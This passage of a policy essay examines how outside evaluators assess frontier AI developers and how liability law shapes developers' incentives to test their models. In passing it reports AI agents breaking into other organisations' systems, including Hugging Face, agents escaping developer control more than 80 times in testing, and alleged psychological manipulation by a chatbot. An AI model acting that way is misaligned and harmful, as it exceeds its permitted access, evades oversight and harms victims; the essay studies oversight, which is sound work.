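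The OpenAI pilots are short. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. A fuller assessment is intended for 2027 but not yet settled. Amodei promised "ongoing" access, but no law requires Anthropic to renew METR's invitation.

OpenAI's terms fall short of the "employee-like access" Sam Altman promised in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial.

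This restriction could keep a lot of information from evaluators. Suppose that 20 of a company's 3,000 employees know about a fault. If an evaluator interviewed 15 randomly chosen employees, it would have only about a 10 per cent chance of speaking to any of those 20. It would be much more likely to learn about the fault if they could approach it privately.

Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but it could also suppress a true account that no written record supports.

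OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the list.

### What readers could check in METR's assessment

METR's November assessment of AI research at Anthropic is the best test so far of what evaluators can learn and pass on. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks. METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

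Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at public models could argue that ability had jumped once, with no lasting change in the pace of progress. Including recent internal models made that argument hard to defend and raised one estimate of the acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR also learned when most of the developer's staff had gained access to one unreleased model, so it could place that model on the same timeline as the public ones.

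But METR worked from Anthropic's records and never tried the unreleased models itself. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose the redactions and list in general terms what was missing.

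| METR's conclusion | What readers could examine | What they had to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Models are improving about twice as fast | The benchmark trend, and how it changes under other assumptions | Scores of unreleased models, key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress |
| AI causes perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration | Staff opinions and informal polls | Part of the evidence for and against other explanations |
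| No obvious bottleneck would stop further acceleration within a year | Little beyond the conclusion | Details of possible bottlenecks, and Anthropic's forecasts |

Readers therefore missed much of the strongest evidence, though they saw some of the weakest. In informal Slack polls, for example, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR gave these polls very little weight.

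Anthropic said it redacted the details because they "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged the redactions made METR's work harder to check but said the details were commercially sensitive. The explanation is convenient for Anthropic, but it may also be right. If faster AI research is dangerous, publishing instructions for it could increase the danger.

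For this assessment, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. In October, it announced a set of categories, and each redaction would have to fit one of them. The next METR report should show whether this restriction makes a difference.

### What governments learn

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, includes a pledge to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic signed the Accord and cited this pledge when it announced METR's access.

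OpenAI presents its four assessments as meeting its commitments under the Accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. If that is right, a company can meet those commitments with pilots that last a few weeks or months and address questions it helped choose.

The government learns what an auditor finds only if somebody passes on the findings. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is independent of OpenAI's executives but is not a regulator. Private evaluators can also get better access than public ones. Ruberry reported that Anthropic turned down the British institute in the same month that Amodei made his promise.

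On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions in an attempt to see what METR had seen. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not provide the full report. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

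On the same day, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the material but does not rule out showing it privately to a committee. His argument is a strong answer to Anthropic's stated reason, though each additional reader increases the risk of a leak. A bank regulator would not have to ask, because its own examiners would have collected the evidence. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic.

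Evaluators can help a regulator even if they report only their conclusions. In the example based on Shavell's model, a uniform standard costs about $1.51 a party more than the ideal. If evaluators reveal only whether each party's potential harm is above $55,000, and the regulator sets one standard for each group, that loss falls to about $0.58. But if the evaluators put one party in five in the wrong group, the loss is about $1.19, even when the regulator allows for the errors. The regulator can therefore do without most of the details, but it needs some way to find out how often the evaluators are right.

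### Independence, staff and authority

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic published its terms, but those terms do not remove the objection about authority.

Gyges discusses METR's independence, quoting its statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Accountants with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit. During the November assessment, Anthropic offered a job to a member of METR's team, who declined it. A colleague without the conflict reviewed the work.

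METR disclosed all of this itself, and it takes no money from Anthropic for these assessments, whereas accountants normally depend on fees from the companies they audit. Stricter rules on social ties would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models. According to EconoTimes, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, says expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Readers would learn more from a second evaluator's attempt to repeat METR's analysis of the redacted evidence than from assurances about personal ties, because it could show whether another evaluator reaches the same conclusion.

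Staffing may be the easiest problem to fix. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, although people with the right skills are scarce. Six people cannot follow everything at a company whose models produce hundreds of millions of records.

The only good reply to the objection about authority is that METR can complain in public. Midway through the November assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on the subject. METR could report that the check had been dropped but could not insist on carrying it out.

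### When an evaluator and a company disagree

The critics and defenders would learn most from a case in which an evaluator published a finding that the company disputed, but the existing cases are milder. After criticising Anthropic's evidence on automated research in May 2026, METR published its original review alongside an updated one and expected Anthropic to revise the public report. The criticism seems to have had an effect, but METR agreed that the risk was very low, so Anthropic did not have to make a hard decision. Nor did it in November, when METR raised its doubt about the early warning threshold but again accepted the overall rating.

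OpenAI's dealings with METR are a closer test of whether evaluators lose access when they contradict a company. In August, METR and Redwood Research published an explanation of the Hugging Face attack that differed from OpenAI's. Three months later, OpenAI announced its new agreement with METR, so METR had not lost its access. But the attack was already public, and the dispute was about the agents' motives, not about whether OpenAI could sell a product.

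A harder case would arise if an evaluator called a model too dangerous just before its release and the company insisted it was safe. It would then matter whether the company delayed the release, kept the evidence in the report, and gave the evaluator the same access to the next model. Later incidents might also show who had been right.

If no such case occurs, evaluators and companies may agree, or evaluators may be avoiding disputes to protect their access. METR has acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. A company can also prevent a dispute by refusing the request that would have led to it. Transluce has promised to publish what it asked OpenAI for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

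## Whether liability makes developers learn more or look away

An evaluator can study only the tests that a company has run or is willing to run, and liability law influences how many there are. A company that expects to pay for harm caused by its models has a reason to study them, so that it can prevent accidents. It may also have a reason not to, because its findings could help a victim win a lawsuit.

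### When a liable company wants to know

Suppose a new product has a 20 per cent chance of containing a hazard that would cause $100 million of harm. A test costs $2 million and shows for certain whether the hazard exists. If it does, a fix costs $30 million and prevents all the harm.

Without the test, leaving the product alone is better, because the $30 million fix costs more than the $20 million of expected harm. With the test, the company fixes the product only if it is dangerous. The expected cost is $2 million for the test plus a 20 per cent chance of the $30 million fix, or $8 million in total, so testing saves society $12 million.

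A strictly liable company that always pays for the harm faces the same costs, $8 million if it tests and $20 million if it doesn't, so it tests. *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) showed that, in general, such a company gains exactly what society gains from studying a risk, so it does the right amount of research.

Under negligence, liability depends on what the court examines. A company that didn't test its product and left it unchanged made a reasonable choice given what it knew. If the court considers only that choice, the company can avoid all liability by staying ignorant. If the court also asks whether the company should have tested, it can't use its ignorance as a defence.

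| Rule, if victims always sue | Company's cost if it tests | Company's cost if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $8 million | $20 million |
| Negligence, judging only how the company used what it knew | $8 million | $0 |
| Negligence, also judging the decision not to test | $8 million | $20 million |

A negligence rule can also encourage too much research, because a company escapes liability once it takes due care. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, attribute this argument to Louis Kaplow and Shavell. If the fix prevents only $60 million of the harm, the test is worth $6 million to society. But a company that tests and makes the fix owes nothing for the remaining $40 million, so the test is worth $14 million to the company if the court expects it to have known about the hazard. The company might therefore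 buy a $10 million test that costs more than it is worth to society.

Insurance can weaken a developer's incentive to learn about its risks. Bajtelsmit and Thistle explain that a cautious company may prefer paying a fixed premium based on average risk over taking a test that could show it needs expensive precautions. Weil's proposal for compulsory insurance would therefore work better if insurers charged less to developers that tested thoroughly.

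Shavell's result also concerns a company that studies its own risk. If ten companies share the hazard and one company's test would inform them all, the information is worth $14 million to each company and $140 million to the group. Even under strict liability, no company would pay $50 million for the test by itself. This is a reason for a public body to fund research into risks that companies share.

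### What court rulings teach other companies

Companies can learn about a danger from another company's lawsuit without doing the research themselves. *Tort Liability and Unawareness* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2019) studies dangers nobody had thought of, such as a new disease or a familiar product that turns out to cause injuries. Under both strict liability and negligence, the first lawsuit makes everyone aware of the danger. Under negligence, the court must also decide how much care was due, and other companies can infer from its decision how large the risk is.

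In the numerical example from Shavell's 1984 model of liability and safety regulation, each level of harm has its own best level of care, so other parties could infer the harm from a court's ruling on due care. If the court set due care at $86.12, they could infer that the harm was $55,000, and if it set due care at $92.10, that the harm was $100,000. Under strict liability, the court would only order payment for the accident that happened, so other companies would have to estimate the risk themselves.

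Real rulings are much less exact, as Chakravarty and colleagues acknowledge. A jury may say only that a company was careless, and a settlement usually produces no ruling. Courts also have to set the right standard of care. Chakravarty and colleagues describe an earlier model in which courts learn it by observing many cases, including some involving well-informed companies. There are few frontier developers, so courts may have to wait a long time for enough cases.

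Court rulings can help when companies neglect research that would benefit their whole industry. Hemel (2016), in *Tort Law as a Public Good*, argues that an industry may neglect a worthwhile precaution because no single company gains enough from finding out whether it is worth taking. He therefore thinks courts should look beyond industry custom when they decide what care was due.

### When ignorance protects the company

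People can learn about a risk from a court case only if someone is able to sue. Wendy Wagner, an American law professor, argues that victims of toxic products often cannot sue, because they need research that only the manufacturer is well placed to do. *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner, 1997) reports that no toxicity research was available for over 80 per cent of the chemicals in commerce.

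A cancer may appear decades after exposure and have many possible causes. The victim needs scientific evidence that the product can cause the disease, and few governments or victims can pay for the studies. A manufacturer that does no research can therefore generally avoid liability. If it does the research and finds a danger, the victim's lawyers can use the findings against it, and even an exemplary testing programme does not reliably protect it from lawsuits. Wagner concludes that it is rational for manufacturers to choose ignorance.

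Wagner distinguishes questions that science cannot answer from those that nobody has paid to answer. To show that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million, researchers would need about six million rodents, half of them as a control group. A company could not reasonably do this, but it could run basic toxicity tests. Wagner objects that courts make victims bear the burden of both kinds of uncertainty.

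Regulation can also give companies a reason not to look for risks. *Commons Ignorance* (Wagner, 2004) finds that American environmental laws require companies to study few of the harms they cause, and that unfavorable findings often lead to fines and tighter restrictions. For example, a company must report an accidental release of a hazardous substance if it believes the amount exceeds a set limit, so one that does not measure the release may have nothing to report. New York's AI law has a similar weakness, because a developer that does not search its records may never learn the facts that start its 72-hour reporting deadline.

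### How both arguments can be right

In Shavell's analysis, a company expects to pay for harm whether or not it tests, while in Wagner's it expects to pay mainly if it does. In the example of the $2 million test, suppose an untested company has only a 10 per cent chance of paying for the harm, but a test that reveals the hazard raises this chance to 80 per cent. The company's expected cost is now $2 million if it doesn't test. It is still $8 million if it does, because after a bad result the company would spend $30 million on the fix to avoid an expected $80 million in liability. The company therefore doesn't test, and society loses the $12 million that testing would have saved.

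The company would test if its chance of paying damages without a test were above 40 per cent. Here, the low chance of paying is enough to explain why it doesn't test. Even if that chance stayed at 10 per cent after a bad test result, the company would not test, because it would not spend $30 million on a fix to avoid $10 million in expected damages.

Fear of creating evidence matters more when the product is already in use. Suppose the hazard, if it exists, has already caused $100 million of harm and will cause another $100 million unless the company fixes it. The company has a 50 per cent chance of having to pay, so not testing has an expected cost of $20 million. If a test would not affect that chance, testing would cost $18 million and the company would test. But if a bad result would raise the chance to 80 per cent, the company would expect to pay more for past harm. Testing would then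 cost $24 million, so the company would not test.

*When Less Liability May Mean More Precaution* (Dana, 2010) reaches a similar conclusion about nanotechnology. Dana says that a manufacturer's decision to investigate depends on whether victims could trace the harm without its research, and on whether the law holds it responsible only for dangers it knew about or also for those it should have discovered. Manufacturers have the most reason to avoid investigating when harm is hard to trace and they are liable only for dangers they knew about.

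### Which case AI resembles

Wagner makes an exception for harms that appear at once and for rare harms that point to a particular substance, because victims can prove these more easily. AI agents that break into other organisations' systems often cause harm of this kind. Hugging Face detected its attackers from its own records within days, and those records contained the name of an OpenAI server. A developer that expects other victims to find similar evidence gains little from staying ignorant of its models' risks.

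Many other harms, like those from Wagner's chemicals, are hard to trace to their cause. The job applicant whose summary wrongly omitted her forklift licence does not know that a model made a mistake. A person who becomes delusional after months of conversations with a chatbot may have been ill already. The developer's logs may be the best evidence in such cases, but nobody outside the company can search them.

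Research on AI models is much cheaper than research on chemicals. If a model completes three million test runs without a failure, a developer can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than about once in a million runs under the same conditions. A study of three million rodents would be impractical. Outsiders can also test public models, though not internal ones. It is still hard to know whether a model would behave the same way outside the test.

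Frontier developers also test for reasons other than liability. They want to know whether a model works, customers ask for results, and some laws require assessments. They publish many unflattering findings that victims can use in court, which suggests they don't generally avoid learning about risk. But they choose which dangers to study, so a company could test a model's hacking ability thoroughly and still avoid studying a harm that builds slowly among its users.

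The searches of July and August 2026 are the best evidence that developers are willing to learn about past harm. Anthropic found break-ins that two of its victims had not noticed, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach, which Services Australia had missed, so both companies produced evidence against themselves. But they searched only after the attack on Hugging Face had attracted wide attention, when ignoring old records would have been harder to defend. *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Lecher, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying in August that it was putting significantly more computing power into monitoring its models' reasoning.

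Lawsuits also give developers reason to worry about what they write down. Seven suits filed in November 2025 claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was psychologically manipulative, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). Florida's attorney general also alleges, in *Attorney General James Uthmeier files first nation state led lawsuit against OpenAI*, that the company suppressed such warnings. If juries punish companies for having received warnings, managers may discourage staff from putting them in writing.

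A developer can't be sure which liability rule will apply. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes claims for both strict product liability and negligence, so the same harm could lead to damages under either. That uncertainty makes it risky to rely on ignorance as a defence.

### What subpoenas and lawsuits have brought out

Legal process can also force companies to hand over what they know. In August 2026, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to keep all its material on the Hugging Face attack, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th.

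Dissatisfied with the response, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November, alleging that it had created a public nuisance and broken the state's Unfair Competition Law. According to the complaint, quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI had supplied "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputes that it has been secretive. In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), it pointed to its technical report and the separate independent report, and said it would continue to share information with Bonta's office.

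According to the complaint, as reported by Smalley, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But the California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) says the company has not answered detailed questions about these incidents. A court can now order OpenAI to produce documents, although this may take months or years.

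The lawsuit could encourage developers to learn more about their models' risks, or discourage them from doing so. Bonta cites OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, made over nearly a decade, as evidence that it knew the danger. He also uses OpenAI's count of incidents against it, which might discourage other developers from counting theirs. But he also accuses OpenAI of inadequate monitoring and of missing signs that its agents had escaped. If the court accepts that accusation, developers could not protect themselves by not looking for problems.

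Any fines may be too small to matter. Smalley reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $200,000 per defendant, though a court might count violations differently. Bonta is also asking for a court order requiring the company to change its practices, which could have a much larger effect.

The federal government has started its own inquiry. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies.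 The FTC also planned to question executives and send demands to other AI organisations. If those organisations include outside evaluators, the agency might obtain evidence that developers redacted from published assessments.

A subpoena can reveal only what a company has recorded, so a company that doesn't test for a danger has no results to hand over. A subpoena would have produced the unread log of the Medicare breach in July 2026, but no finding that OpenAI's agent had caused it.

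### How a settlement exposed trials of another drug

Legal action can also reveal things that nobody was looking for. In 2004, New York's attorney general sued the drug maker GlaxoSmithKline, alleging that it had concealed trials of its antidepressant paroxetine in children. To settle, the company paid $2.5 million and agreed to post summaries of its trials online, including trials of other drugs.

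Two outside researchers, Nissen and Wolski (2007), used these summaries to study rosiglitazone, GSK's diabetes drug. In the *New England Journal of Medicine*, they pooled 42 trials with about 28,000 patients and found that the drug raised the odds of a heart attack by 43 per cent. Across all the trials, there were only 86 heart attacks among patients on the drug and 72 in the comparison groups, so most individual trials could have shown very little.

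GSK had already pooled its trials and given the FDA a similar warning in 2006, but doctors and patients had not heard about it, so the settlement mainly informed the public. The FDA added a boxed warning later in 2007 and restricted the drug in 2010. It lifted most of the restrictions in 2013, after a re-examination of a large trial found no increased risk of heart attack. Outsiders can use public data to question a company's judgement, but they can also raise an alarm that later evidence does not support.

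A settlement with an AI developer could similarly require it to publish incidents and test results in a standard form, including those unrelated to the lawsuit. But drug makers have to run trials to sell their products. An AI developer that had to publish test results but didn't have to run tests could respond by running fewer.

### Testing duties, presumptions and safe harbours

The law could require developers to run certain tests. Wagner notes that American law already does this for pesticides. In the example, a company that has to test would fix the hazard, because a bad result gives it an 80 per cent chance of having to pay. The regulator needs to know which tests are worthwhile, but not how dangerous each model is. It also needs to tell a serious test from a token one, which is difficult when results depend on how hard the tester tried.

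Courts could instead presume that an untested product caused the harm a standard test would have looked for, unless the company proves otherwise. This would make the company responsible for uncertainty it could have prevented, as Wagner wants. In the example, the presumption only has to raise an untested company's chance of paying from 10 per cent to more than 40 per cent. But victims still have to know whom to sue. If only 20 per cent learn that a model played a part, no presumption can raise the chance above 20 per cent. Courts would also have to limit the presumption to questions a test could answer, or developers would pay for harms they could not have investigated.

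GovAI recommends trying a safe harbour for companies that report candidly. The effect of a safe harbour depends on what it protects. The table shows how each remedy applies to the original example, in which the company tests before release.

| Law | Company's cost without a test | Company's cost with a test | What the company does | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | $2 million | $8 million | Does not test | $20 million |
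| Duty to test | Not allowed | $8 million | Tests and fixes | $8 million |
| Presumption that raises an untested company's chance of paying to 50% | $10 million | $8 million | Tests and fixes | $8 million |
| Safe harbour that keeps the chance at 10% after a bad test | $2 million | $4 million | Does not test | $20 million |
| Duty to test with the same safe harbour | Not allowed | $4 million | Tests but does not fix | $22 million |

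The last combination is worse than no remedy, because the company learns of the danger and then has too little reason to act. A better safe harbour would cover past harm only. In the example of a product already in use, the company's chance of paying for past harm would stay at 50 per cent after a bad result, but it would still face an 80 per cent chance of paying for any later harm it failed to prevent. Testing would again cost $18 million, less than the $20 million cost of not testing, and the company would both test and fix the hazard.

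Dana's proposal for nanotechnology makes a similar distinction. Manufacturers that tested their products before and after sale would be protected from claims that they had tested too little, but not from claims about how they responded to dangers they knew of. The government would oversee the tests, and the public could see key results. Because victims would lose some claims, every company would have to carry insurance, with subsidies for those that tested. Dana adds that the offer of protection would give regulators something to bargain with when they asked for information.

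For AI, a duty to test suits dangers that regulators can already describe, such as agents reaching the internet from isolated environments. Protection from liability for past harm would be most useful for searches of old logs, where nobody can say in advance what a developer should look for. A developer should lose that protection if it delays telling the victims.

### How to tell whether developers look away

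Researchers could compare how much research developers do on harms that are easy to trace to them and on harms that are hard to trace. If liability encourages ignorance, developers would likely do less research on harms that victims cannot trace, even when those harms are equally serious. The comparison would need to account for the cost and commercial value of the research, since a hacking test may also help a company sell a security product.

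Changes over time would be more informative. If the California lawsuit makes developers cautious about creating evidence, they might keep logs for shorter periods, drop tests from their published reports, or move safety discussions to conversations with lawyers, which courts usually cannot see. If it makes them learn more, they should search more records and find incidents sooner. New reporting laws take effect in New York and Illinois in January 2027, so researchers would have to separate the laws' effects from the lawsuit's.

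The most direct evidence of whether liability makes developers look away would be a record of tests that staff proposed and managers refused, with the reasons given at the time. Embedded evaluators could keep this record. Refusing a test because of its cost would be weak evidence of deliberate ignorance, especially if the company later ran a cheaper version. Refusing one because the results might have to be disclosed in court would be strong evidence, as would an instruction to delete logs before anyone had searched them.
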